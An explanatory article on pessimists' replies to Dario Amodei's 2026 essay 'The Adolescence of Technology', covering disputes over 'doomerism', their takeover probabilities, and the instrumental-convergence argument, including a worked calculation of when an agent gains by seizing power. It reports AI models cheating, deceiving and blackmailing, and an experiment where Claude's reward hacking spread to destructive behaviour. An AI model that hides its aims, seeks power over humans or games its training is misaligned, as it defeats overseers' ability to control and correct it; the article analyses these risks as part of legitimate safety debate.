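# How AI pessimists received Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"

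## The January 2026 essay and the people who criticised it

*The Adolescence of Technology* is an essay of about 20,000 words on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published it on his personal blog on 26 January 2026. The news site Axios, which had the 38-page text in advance, described it in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the good that AI could do, and said he wrote it to jar people and provoke a public debate. Few of the dangers he listed were new, and Jeremy Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that Amodei had warned for years about AI-assisted bioweapons, loss of human control, lost jobs and concentrated wealth. Kahn found the language starker this time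 and some of the timelines shorter, and he thought the essay's specific remedies were more newsworthy than its warnings.

Some of the longest replies came from people who worry about AI more than Amodei does. They are pessimists only in the sense that they put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above what he implies, and none of them calls it certain. They thought Amodei had understated the danger, even though he heads an AI company and had told the public that his industry's product could end in disaster.

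### Powerful AI and the country of geniuses

Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of "powerful AI". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It can do anything a person can do from a computer, including browsing the internet, ordering materials and giving people instructions. It completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment remotely. The computing resources used to train it can also run millions of copies, which work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

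Amodei thinks this could be one to two years away, but that it could also be considerably further out. He assumes a decent chance that it happens within one to two years and a very strong chance that it happens within the next few. One reason is the record of the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. As developers add computing power and training tasks, AI systems get predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill. The other reason is a feedback loop in which AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on the next models. He suspects that one generation of AI may build the next without human help in as little as one to two years. If the exponential trend continues, he writes, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything.

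Amodei's record as a forecaster is decent but imperfect. Kahn recalls that in early 2025 Amodei predicted AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This largely came true inside Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was about 20% to 40%.

Amodei asks the reader to take the country of geniuses literally. He imagines that in about 2027 a nation of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world, all of them much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. This nation takes ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world can take. He then asks what should worry the national security adviser of a major state, and gives five answers.

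1. Autonomy risks: the country may have hostile goals of its own, and it may be able to dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing. Without the metaphor, this is the danger that AI systems act on harmful aims that nobody gave them.
2. Misuse for destruction: the geniuses follow orders, so a terrorist or a disturbed loner can hire them. Biology frightens Amodei most here, because an AI could walk an unskilled person through making a weapon that might kill millions.
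3. Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a rogue company controls the country and uses it to dominate everyone else. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest concern, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic states with large datacentres, and finally AI companies, his own included.
4. Economic disruption: the country is peaceful, and simply so productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth in very few hands. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.
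5. Indirect effects: a century of progress squeezed into a decade brings troubles of its own, such as radical changes to human biology, unhealthy dependence on AI, and a loss of purpose.

Amodei thinks a competent official would report this country as perhaps the most serious national security threat ever. He then describes each of the five dangers in turn and proposes defences. Their order matters to the dispute that followed, because his discussion of destructive misuse starts by supposing that the autonomy problem has been solved, and his discussion of economics sets the security risks aside. The pessimists mostly criticise his treatment of the first danger, autonomy, since a world that had lost control of its AI systems would have no chance to debate tax policy.

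### Three rules and a verdict

Before any of this, Amodei sets out three rules for discussing AI risk. The first is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. The critics objected to the word. Another rule is to acknowledge uncertainty, because AI may advance more slowly than he expects, some or all of the dangers may never arise, and others he has not considered may arise instead.

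Amodei's third rule is to intervene "as surgically as possible". He considers voluntary safety measures by companies an easy choice. He believes governments will also have to act to some extent, but warns that laws can destroy economic value, coerce people who doubt the risks, and backfire. He therefore wants rules to be simple and no more burdensome than necessary. He thinks there is a decent chance that much more significant action will eventually be needed, but says this will depend on stronger evidence of danger than exists today.

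Amodei thinks people can overcome the risks if they act decisively and carefully. He adds, "I would even say our odds are good," but gives no number. On autonomy, he calls misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intend, "a real risk with a measurable probability", but he rejects the idea that first principles make it inevitable or even probable. These remarks are consistent with either a 2% or a 20% chance of catastrophe, so critics who say they rate the danger higher than he does are comparing their own figures with an impression of his view.

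### Who the critics are

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted and answered passages from the essay almost section by section in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm even when they are misaligned. He wrote a point-by-point comment, sorted into what he disputed, agreed with and appreciated.

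Harlan Stewart works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superhuman AI for about two decades, but he criticised the essay on his own behalf. He posted his objections on X, then discussed them with Liron Shapira, host of the programme Doom Debates, in an interview that Shapira published as *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. Shapira was not a neutral questioner, since he had invited Stewart after reading the posts and agreeing with nearly all of them.

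Mowshowitz's review briefly mentions three more people. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, pointed out that a book already set out the pessimists' actual position. In objecting to the end of the essay, which he reads as a commitment to keep racing, Mowshowitz says he broadly agrees with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for the forecast *AI 2027*.

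These are a few published critics, not a survey. Most belong to the circle of writers and researchers around MIRI and LessWrong, and Shapira places himself and Stewart in what he calls "the MIRI cluster". They also read and quote each other. Mowshowitz reproduces Stewart's posts at length and sends his readers to Greenblatt. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no connection to each other. Greenblatt says that some employees on Anthropic's alignment science team think the risk is much higher than Amodei does, which would mean the view is held well outside this circle, but he doesn't name them.

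Amodei also has critics who think his warnings are too alarmed. He mentions US policymakers who deny that AI poses any risk, and people who attribute his 2025 warning about jobs to an economic fallacy. Some of the press was wry about Amodei himself. Quartz described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Kahn called the essay in part a "novella-length marketing message", since the safety measures Amodei recommends also distinguish Anthropic's products from its rivals', though he did not think Amodei was insincere.

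### How worried they are

The critics' probabilities circulate as if they all answered one question. They answer several.

| Who | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | about 40% | Misaligned AI systems take over |
| Greenblatt | about 20% | The same, if Anthropic leads its rivals by three months |
| Shapira | about 50%, "creeping up" | The future holds less value than the past, judged a couple of decades from now |
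| Stewart | 75% | The same question, when Shapira pressed him for one number |
| Stewart | 60–90% | Superintelligent AI kills everyone |
| Stewart | over 90% | Disaster follows if someone builds superintelligence with current methods |

Greenblatt's 40% is his estimate for AI takeover, by which he means AI systems acquiring resources in ways people would reasonably call illegitimate. He includes cases where many humans survive with a share of what is left. A carefully planned capture of governments would count even without violence, but AI systems coming to own almost everything through ordinary trade would not. He still regards a violent takeover that kills most people as a central bad outcome.

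Stewart's range is for the death of everyone, a mostly narrower event than the one Greenblatt estimates, though Greenblatt's definition would exclude a case in which a human ordered the killing and the AI obeyed. Even the lower end of Stewart's range is above Greenblatt's figure, so the two men disagree by more than the gap between 40% and 60%. Stewart told Shapira that he gives a range to make clear that he is describing a belief, not measuring anything. His figure of over 90% assumes that a superintelligence appeared tomorrow, built with today's techniques. His overall estimate is lower because people might refrain from building one: "Most of my optimism comes from maybe we won't do that."

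Greenblatt's 20% is also conditional, and he offers it as an optimistic case for Anthropic. He thinks the risk would fall substantially further if Anthropic had a lead of two or three years and used it well for safety, but he doubts it will get one. Mowshowitz gives no probability of catastrophe in his review, but he writes that the world is about to go down a path "likely to kill literally everyone", which taken at face value means a probability above 50%.

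The pessimists mostly expect powerful AI later than Amodei does, so shorter timelines don't explain why they are more frightened. Mowshowitz gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Greenblatt puts it at about 25% within three years and 50% within eight, and he thinks Amodei is wrong to say "cannot possibly". He argues that extending the trend in the length of software task that AI can complete gives roughly five years until AI can do year-long software tasks with 80% reliability, and software is a field where AI is relatively strong. Shapira is nearest to Amodei. He agrees that one to two years is quite possible, but says it could be five or even ten. The disagreement over risk is therefore about what happens once such systems exist, and how far beyond the level of human genius they would then go.

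### What they praised

All of these critics accept the essay's broad warning. Greenblatt opened by agreeing with what he took to be its core message, that AI poses massive risks and it isn't clear that humanity will manage them well. Amodei's imaginary official speaks of the worst national security threat in a century, "possibly ever", and Greenblatt would drop the "possibly". He was glad that Amodei had stated his views publicly and fairly clearly. He singled out the demand for a hard line against democratic governments turning AI on their own people, which he thought was courageous and might hurt Anthropic politically.

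Mowshowitz called the essay good in many respects and "a mild positive update on Anthropic". He thought it would work best on readers who know the basics, have not thought much about them, and will listen because of who wrote it. His response to Amodei's case against selling advanced chips to China was little more than "Well said." He also admires the document of values that Anthropic uses to train Claude and considers it the best approach anyone can currently implement, but he doubts that it is enough by itself. He contrasted Amodei with Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose writings he described as being about cool ideas and raising revenue.

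Stewart's praise was more guarded. He told Shapira that the bar for AI executives is low and that he was pleased to see Amodei engage with the subject at all. He liked the passage in which Amodei looks past the cycles of hype and disappointment to the steady growth in what AI can do. Stewart thinks the public needs to understand both that AI is becoming extremely powerful and that this could be very dangerous, and that it is a little risky to persuade people of the power without the danger. Amodei had at least tried to convey both. But Stewart disagreed a lot with the parts of the essay that touched on what he cares about most. Mowshowitz saw the trouble in the same place, writing that Amodei is at his weakest when he criticises people more worried than himself.

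## "Doomerism" and the language of risk

Amodei puts most of his criticism of people more worried than he is into one paragraph near the start of the essay. That paragraph contains four claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

1. Doom is not inevitable.
2. Believing that it is inevitable helps to bring it about, so the belief is self-fulfilling as well as false.
3. Some people think about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". Amodei counts this as doomerism too.
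4. In 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, often through sensationalist social media accounts. Their language was reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. This made a political backlash inevitable, and the subject became polarised and gridlocked.

Amodei exempts from this complaint the many people who, he writes, have thought about AI risk soberly and analytically for years. In a footnote he extends it to optimists: his 2024 essay had warned against treating AI's benefits as a prophecy of salvation, and he thinks prophecies of doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons. In another footnote he says Anthropic argued for a cautious, evidence-based approach when worrying about AI was popular and still does now that it isn't. He regrets the swing in political mood because he believes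 the real danger is considerably closer in 2026 than it was in 2023.

### Who is a doomer?

The critics object that Amodei portrays them as believing catastrophe is inevitable, when none of them disputes that people could avoid it. Stewart told Shapira that the important question is whether the risk is high enough to justify changing course, and that arguing against "inevitable" doom misses this question. If he thought doom was inevitable, he said, "I would just be relaxing." Campaigning against a catastrophe doesn't prove that someone thinks it avoidable, since people sometimes fight for causes they privately consider lost. Stewart's estimate of the risk is better evidence, because even its upper end, 90%, leaves some chance of survival.

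Amodei had some basis for the word, though. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a bestselling book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is conditional, but it has no "probably". They claim that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and they want people not to build it. Amodei thinks that stopping is not a realistic option. Someone who agreed with him about that, and with the book about the consequences of building superintelligence, would have to conclude that doom is inevitable. But MIRI's people think the world could still stop, and Amodei thinks the book is wrong about the consequences, so neither is a doomer in the strict sense.

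Greenblatt agrees that some people who say the risk is very high are unreasonable and sensationalist, but he objects that Amodei lets them stand for the view itself, when a reasonable person can think AI takeover very likely. He calls such opponents "weak men", who, unlike straw men, are real people but are among the worst defenders of their position. Everything Amodei says about social media accounts could therefore be true and still mislead readers about people like Greenblatt, who puts the risk at about 40%. Greenblatt adds that Amodei wouldn't want to answer for everyone who thinks the risk is lower, since some of them are sensationalist too. He finds the tactic especially dangerous when the person using it seems to be reassuring the world about his own conduct.

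A LessWrong commenter who was glad overall that Amodei had written the essay tried to separate its unfair rhetoric from reasonable differences in worldview. The commenter thought it was unfair to lump a quasi-religious attitude together with a plain belief that AI will probably do massive harm. They also counted as unfair the apparent purpose of doing so, which was to make Anthropic look like the reasonable middle ground, though they didn't strongly object to that aim and only thought there were better ways to pursue it. They saw Amodei's degree of worry about bad actors misusing AI as an ordinary disagreement. They were unsure how to classify his case against slowing down, which might be self-serving or might just be a judgement they didn't share.

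Amodei also never says who the doomers are. Stewart argues, in posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, that this gives Amodei plausible deniability, and he told Shapira that people can't defend themselves against a charge that names no one. Shapira says Amodei is on record as having had deep conversations with Yudkowsky and others from MIRI in 2014, so he knows the strongest argument and uses the vagueness to dismiss it along with the weakest. Bensinger has complained that readers can't check Amodei's account of MIRI's argument if they don't know whose argument it is.

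A charitable explanation for leaving the pessimists unnamed is that Amodei didn't want to quarrel with particular people, though he was willing to name an opponent on the other side. To show that he isn't attacking a straw man, he adds a footnote naming Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, as someone he understands to believe that AI would never do anything dangerous unprompted. He could have done the same for the pessimists.

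The comparison with religion caused the most personal offence. Shapira accepts that some people expect an AI apocalypse because of scripture, or think AI is the Antichrist, but he considers MIRI's people about the least religious anyone could find. Mowshowitz calls the term an ad hominem attack and says that a future with powerful AI is bound to sound like science fiction. He also finds the criticism "pretty rich" from the head of a company named Anthropic, in an essay that opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*.

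Amodei's own essay sometimes resembles religion or science fiction. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, and writes that our survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul". One of his examples of what could go wrong is an AI that believes it is inside a video game, with a footnote to the novel *Ender's Game*. If this resemblance discredited a warning, it would discredit his. It may affect how an audience reacts, but not whether the warning is correct.

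### Does believing in doom cause it?

Amodei's passage on doomerism doesn't explain how the belief would bring about the disaster. Stewart suggested to Shapira that the natural mechanism is inaction, since people persuaded that nothing can be done will do nothing. Shapira accepted that spreading such a message would be harmful, but said people in his camp aren't spreading it. He added that preventing misalignment is a technical problem, which "doesn't get solved by believing that it's solved." He has heard the same charge from Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, and Audrey Tang, a cybersecurity ambassador for Taiwan, and compares it to worrying about a cannon's recoil. He grants that warnings may have some perverse effects, but says they should mainly help people avoid the danger.

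The cannon analogy assumes what Shapira needs to show. A cannon's recoil is reliably weaker than its shot, but a frightening forecast could do more harm than good, for example by driving talented people out of safety research or convincing a government that it had to build the technology before its rivals did. Neither Shapira nor Amodei offers evidence on whether forecasts of doom have had such effects. Still, the charge only works against people who believe doom is certain. Anyone who believes doom is likely unless people act has more reason to act than someone who expects things to turn out fine. Amodei relies on this when he says he wants to "jolt people awake".

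### The label applied to a careful pessimist

Is someone a doomer if she puts the chance of catastrophe at 75%, argues for that figure from openly stated premises, and works full-time on a treaty to restrict AI? Stewart comes close to this description. He gave Shapira the same figure, and his hope depends on people choosing not to build superintelligence.

She doesn't think doom is inevitable, because she sees a one in four chance of avoiding it. Her belief isn't obviously self-fulfilling either, since it is her reason for working on the treaty. It is harder to judge whether she is "quasi-religious", because Amodei doesn't define the term. If it means holding a belief that no evidence could change, her stated premises count in her favour because other people can challenge them, though she might refuse to listen. If it means sounding like a prophet, even a calm sentence such as "this will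 probably kill everyone" might qualify because of its subject.

One part of Amodei's description, calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, could fit her. A treaty that stopped the most advanced AI work would be an extreme measure by his standards, and he thinks stronger measures need stronger evidence than exists today. She would reply that a 75% chance of catastrophe easily justifies the treaty. They would then be arguing about whether 75% is right, and Amodei would have to win that argument before he could fairly apply the label to her. In the LessWrong commenter's terms, this is a difference in worldview, and calling it doomerism makes it look like a character flaw.

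Elsewhere in the essay Amodei does disagree with her on the substance, since he denies that first principles make misalignment even probable, let alone inevitable. But he sets out to refute the argument that it is inevitable, which he attributes to "many who adopt the doomerism I described above". He therefore groups careful pessimists who make a version of that argument with the sensationalists. Whether the argument assumes a "monomaniacal" AI is a separate dispute.

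### What caused the backlash

Mowshowitz calls Amodei's history of the backlash a false narrative. He thinks the backlash came primarily from a coordinated effort by powerful people and economic interests, who in his view constantly use far more sensational and quasi-religious language than the pessimists. He singles out the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called AI the "Philosopher's Stone", and accuses him of acting in bad faith. He also blames the passage of time. Nobody had died yet, so people concluded that the warnings were overblown, as they have with warnings about nuclear war.

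Mowshowitz concedes that his own side made mistakes. The worst he mentions is the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Another was that several proposed laws would have covered AI models trained with too little computing power to warrant regulation. He says he objected to both at the time. But he considers some overreach normal in any important political cause, and thinks most of the people involved have been extraordinarily restrained.

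Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz gives much evidence for his account. Amodei doesn't name a post, a proposal, or a politician who changed sides because of one. Mowshowitz does name a suspect, but a florid phrase from Andreessen shows only that optimists can sound religious too, not that anyone coordinated anything. Mowshowitz's concessions slightly support Amodei's account, because the pause letter is an example of the overreach Amodei describes, although Mowshowitz doesn't say it caused the backlash.

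Amodei says in a footnote that the public, unlike policymakers, seems very concerned about AI risks. This counts against his explanation, because if alarming language on social media had put people off, one would expect the public to have become less concerned too. The evidence isn't decisive, since he adds that some of the concern is about jobs and some about AI's water use, so people may worry about AI without having listened to the loudest voices of 2023.

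In the other remark, near the end of the essay, Amodei says US policymakers have largely rejected even the modest measures that Anthropic supports because of money. AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, he writes, so even the simplest measures are hard to get through. This is close to Mowshowitz's explanation, and it would hold even if nobody had ever posted anything sensational.

Anthropic's own experience points the same way. Amodei says the company has been cautious and judicious all along, and his tone is measured, yet David Sacks, as White House AI tsar, has cast him as one of the "doomers" getting in the way of progress. One could answer that wilder voices had already discredited the subject. That may well have combined with the industry's wish to avoid regulation, which gives it every reason to quote the most excitable pessimists it can find. Separating the two causes would take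 evidence about what changed particular legislators' minds, and neither writer provides any.

Stewart thinks Amodei is now adding to the backlash, whatever started it. He told Shapira that it is odd for Amodei to warn that drastic proposals will sound crazy while calling the people who make them quasi-religious. Shapira said Amodei is influential enough to widen the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public treats as respectable, but has narrowed it instead. Mowshowitz links to a summary of the essay on X, with about three million views, that presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. The critics feared this reading, though a single post is weak evidence of how readers in general took the essay.

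### Whether the essay is too quiet

The same critics think Amodei himself is not blunt enough. Mowshowitz contrasts Amodei's term "autonomy risks" with "AI takeover" and "everyone dies", and says that many people would rather not listen and that a mild term makes it easy for them not to. Greenblatt thinks Amodei should have said explicitly that he means the deaths of many, most or all people and the loss of human control over the future. He says that someone skimming the essay might not realise this, and that a substantial chance that most people die ought to be jarring.

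Amodei's list of five dangers supports the pessimists' criticism of his wording. Two of the names, "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power", include the result, but "autonomy risks" mentions only a property that a self-driving car also has.

The text under the heading is much blunter. Amodei imagines AI systems deciding to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or because they think they are in a game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. He says that a powerful model with a psychotic or violent personality could do the same. He writes of "existential danger" and, near the end, of the possibility that humanity will "succumb to slavery and destruction". These passages show that he is worried about more than awkward software. Stewart has a point in calling the treatment roundabout, because Amodei raises extermination here through strange hypothetical cases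 and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

Shapira objects more to the essay's tone than to its vocabulary. He says it has a "missing mood", meaning that it lacks the alarm one would expect from someone who believed what it says. Amodei thinks superhuman AI may be a year or two away, and Stewart reads him as conceding that companies can't yet reliably control it. Shapira thinks someone in that position should sound terrified of getting it wrong. He says the essay will look like a joke if everyone is in the grave two years from now. Stewart agrees and says, "The house is on fire."

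Shapira exaggerates when he calls this mood completely absent. Amodei found the essay daunting to write, says he can feel "the clock ticking down", and ends with "We have no time to lose." At one point Shapira portrays him as tentatively pointing at unemployment, which is unfair, because the essay lists hostile AI first among its risks. The LessWrong commenter was glad to see it there. Amodei describes a hard fight that he believes humanity can win, which fits his stated belief that the odds are good. Much of what Shapira hears as a missing mood is probably Amodei's lower estimate of the risk.

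The essay doesn't give that estimate, and Amodei writes that he doesn't intend anything in it "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". But in an onstage interview, he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Bensinger objects that Amodei gave the figure only when someone asked, and that people outside the field have no idea what "really, really badly" means. He thinks a company building something this dangerous should put its warning in plain terms where the public can't miss it. If Amodei had put a figure like that near the top of the essay and explained what it covers, he would have answered much of the complaint about the essay's mood without changing its tone.

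Amodei has reason to use mild language, because he is writing partly for sceptical American policymakers and wants a case for caution that can survive changes in political fashion. Mowshowitz thinks the essay works best for readers who haven't thought much about AI risk. Such a reader might stop at "everyone dies" but continue past "autonomy risks", and so reach the passages on extermination already knowing some of the argument. But Mowshowitz worries that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying."

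Shapira has tried blunt language on strangers. When he suggests to people with no technical background that AI might go rogue and kill everybody, he says, about three-quarters of them nod along, and some told him on camera that they expect it to happen. This is weaker evidence than a survey, since it comes from his own conversations and from street interviews he did around the launch of a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. He admits that the people who agree with him may not worry about it, because the idea isn't quite real to them. They also weren't policymakers, the readers Amodei most needs to keep.

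## Whether the essay describes the power-seeking argument fairly

Amodei complains about the pessimists' tone, but he also tries to answer their reasoning. He describes their position as the claim that training will inevitably lead powerful AI to seek power or deceive people, and he places it at one end of a range. At the other end is the view he attributes to LeCun, that AI is no more likely to become dangerous unprompted than a robot vacuum cleaner. Amodei rejects LeCun's view because AI systems have already shown obsessions, deception, blackmail and cheating, and because training them is more like growing something than building it.

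That claim rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek power, resources and self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. Mowshowitz observes that Amodei cites the idea without naming it. The critics complain that Amodei misdescribes the argument they build on it.

### Two versions of the argument

Amodei says the usual argument goes back at least 20 years. His version has five steps.

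1. Developers train a model in many environments to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug.
2. Some strategies help with all of these goals, and a key one is to gain as much power as possible.
3. The model generalises this lesson. It develops either an inherent tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning about each task that predictably leads it to seek power as a means.
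4. It treats the real world as one more task and seeks power there too, at people's expense.
5. Once it is intelligent and independent enough, it takes control of the world and its resources. It disempowers or destroys humanity, probably as a side effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from a different starting point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. Their argument is roughly as follows.

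1. Developers using current methods can't reliably choose or predict an AI's ultimate goals, so a superintelligence could end up with very strange ones.
2. An AI that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to behave as though it wants something. By this *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page of the supplement, means that it reliably steers towards certain outcomes and adapts when obstacles appear. It needn't have human feelings.
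3. Whatever those outcomes are, survival, resources, better technology and a lack of rivals make them easier to reach. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement, compares this to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.
4. A capable enough planner will see this and act on it, hiding what it is doing until people can no longer stop it.
5. Happy, free, living humans are not the best means to any of its goals, so humanity loses everything to the AI's indifference.

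In Amodei's version, power-seeking is a tendency that the model picks up because power was useful during training, whereas in the book's version the AI needs no such tendency, because it can work out that power would help, as it works out anything else. Shapira gives the example of an AI good enough to earn money for its owner. It would also know what it would take to get all the money in the world, since the dirty tricks exist whether or not anyone trained it to use them.

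Amodei didn't invent his version of the argument. Shapira admits that the book also describes how training could produce power-seeking, and the second half of Amodei's third step, in which the model reasons its way to seeking power, is close to the book's argument. But Amodei presents even this reasoning as a lesson generalised from training, and his rebuttal depends on that, because it says that how a model will generalise from millions of environments is extremely hard to predict. This objection is strong against his own third step but much weaker against the book's, which is about what helps an agent get what it wants and would hold if nobody had ever trained an AI. The objection does bear on the book's first two steps, because training determines which goals an AI ends up with and how persistently it pursues them.

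Amodei also makes the conclusion sound more certain than the book's supplement does. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the "almost" in "almost any goal". They think a superintelligence that cares deeply about people is possible, but they expect disaster from a race to build ones that don't.

### Theory, proof and hands-on experience

Amodei accuses the pessimists of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how easily a neat story can be wrong. More than a decade of working with messy systems has made him somewhat sceptical of theorising about them.

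Stewart told Shapira that it is strange to fault an argument for not being a proof, or a theory for being a theory. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so any prediction about one needs a theory to connect it with what people have observed. Stewart is right that an argument can justify serious worry without being a proof. To show that the power-seeking argument doesn't even make misalignment probable, Amodei has to find a flaw in its premises, and he says it rests on many hidden assumptions.

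Shapira also thinks Amodei makes too much of his experience. He says outsiders get feedback from reality too, because they predict what the next models will do and then see whether they were right. He gives Amodei "an extra point" for building the systems but doubts that the difference is fundamental. He compares Amodei's appeal to experience to Sam Altman's comment that Yudkowsky isn't close enough to the details of the technology. Stewart doubts that Amodei has special knowledge that disproves instrumental convergence, and says he should share it if he does.

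People who build AI probably know more about how training goes wrong, since they see failures that never reach the public. That experience is relevant to how models generalise, but much less so to whether power is useful. Stewart argues that people can observe instrumental convergence throughout nature, games and human society. A LessWrong commenter adds economics and computer security, and turns Amodei's accusation around by suggesting that people who build AI every day may be the ones who don't realise how well other fields support the idea. Another commenter replies that a theory's success in economics doesn't justify applying it everywhere.

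AI training also differs from markets and natural selection, which tend to eliminate competitors that fail to gather resources. AI developers choose which models to keep, and they can reject one that grabs too much if they notice. The comparisons therefore support the claim that power is useful much better than they support the claim that training will produce models that seek it.

Amodei explains only one assumption behind the simple argument for power-seeking, which concerns the AI's goals. In a footnote, he says the argument relies on several others, but he doesn't list them, so readers can't assess them. He thinks these assumptions should make people less worried about the power-seeking scenario but more worried about dangerous behaviour that nobody has predicted.

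### One goal or a hundred

Amodei says the argument implicitly assumes that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which they pursue in a "clean, consequentialist manner". A consequentialist agent chooses actions by how well their expected results serve its goals.

Mowshowitz calls this a clear straw man and quotes Yudkowsky's reply. Pessimists have often talked about an AI that wants only paperclips. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a LessWrong post, traces this thought experiment to 2003, though whether Yudkowsky or the philosopher Nick Bostrom came up with it is disputed. Yudkowsky says pessimists used one goal because it is easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would give exactly the same results. The supplement to his book imagines an AI that cares about as many as ten million strange things. Stewart adds that anyone who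 wants three things can describe them as the single goal of having some of each.

A calculation shows why the number of goals might not matter. Suppose an agent makes paperclips and staples, and counts each paperclip as 2 points and each staple as 3. If it works normally, it makes 100 paperclips and 50 staples, worth 350 points. It could instead try to gain power first, with probability *p* of success. It would then make *k* times as many of each if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

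For any number of products, the value of normal work is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* is the amount of a product and each *w* is how much the agent values a unit of it. Trying for power yields *kV* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is *pkV*. As long as *V* is positive, the agent prefers power whenever *pk* is greater than 1. If it has a 20% chance of increasing its output tenfold, *pk* is 2, and trying for power is worth 700 points on average against 350 for normal work. The weights and the number of products don't affect the choice.

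Now suppose the agent also objects to taking power, and loses *C* points if it tries. Trying is then worth *pkV* − *C*, and the agent prefers normal work whenever

*C* > (*pk* − 1)*V*.

In the example, any penalty above 350 points is enough. With a penalty of 1,000, trying for power is worth −300, and the agent makes paperclips and staples as before.

Yudkowsky is therefore right that going from one goal to a hundred doesn't by itself make an AI safer. But the hundred goals in his reply are all for things an AI could get more of with power, and an aversion to taking power is a different kind of goal. Amodei could say that good training gives a model this aversion. Mowshowitz allows for such a goal when he writes that power is useful for any goal "it does not directly contradict".

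The pessimists could answer that a fixed penalty may be too small. If power multiplied output by 10,000 instead of ten, the penalty would have to exceed 699,650 points. An absolute refusal to take power would avoid this problem, but developers would have to instil it reliably, and it would have to cover every indirect way of gaining power. They couldn't tell whether they had succeeded from the agent's behaviour while it is weak, because with only a 5% chance of a tenfold gain, *pk* is 0.5, and the agent would work normally even without a penalty.

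The example also assumes that more output is always better. If the agent had no use for anything beyond 400 points, a 20% chance of power would be worth only 80 points, and it would keep its safe 350. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this assumption when they refer to open-ended preferences that the AI can never fully satisfy. An agent with more goals is more likely to have at least one that is open-ended, but also more likely to have at least one that forbids taking power.

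A LessWrong commenter defends Amodei against the charge of a straw man. The commenter argues that a consequentialist superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples would, by default, fill the universe with whatever molecules counted as either and took the fewest resources to make. If it had a hundred simple goals with returns that diminished at different rates, it would put almost all its resources into the one whose returns diminished most slowly. It would look monomaniacal despite having many goals. The commenter thinks Amodei's main mistake was to call this single-mindedness a hidden assumption, when it was a conclusion the pessimists had carefully argued for.

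This is a good defence of the word "monomaniacal". Mowshowitz says that, for a sufficiently advanced AI, a set of complex goals "collapses to the same thing" as one narrow goal. But the mistake that the commenter concedes is serious. Single-mindedness is the argument's conclusion about much more capable systems, not an assumption, so Amodei can't refute the argument just by showing that today's models have many motives. He has to show why those motives wouldn't collapse in the way the pessimists expect.

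### Personas and the planning engine

Amodei's reason is that a model learns from a vast amount of human writing in pre-training and inherits many humanlike motives or "personas" from it. A persona is roughly a character that the model can adopt. He thinks later training mostly selects among these characters rather than giving the model a new goal. This training can also teach the model how to do its tasks, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods purely from a goal.

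In a footnote, Amodei mentions a more ambitious hypothesis, which Anthropic's researchers are testing. A model that predicts a novel has to predict what the characters will say, and the mechanisms that drive Claude may have begun as ways of simulating such characters. If so, Claude's behaviour would come from trying to act as one consistent character, and researchers should be able to find something like psychological traits inside the model.

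One of Anthropic's experiments supports the persona theory. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where it could. According to Amodei, Claude decided after cheating that it must be a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. The experiment used real production training environments, so critics can't dismiss it as artificial. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the environments. Permission to cheat wouldn't obviously change the plans of an agent that only calculated which actions would bring it more power. The fix makes more sense if the model's behaviour depends partly on what kind of character it takes itself to be.

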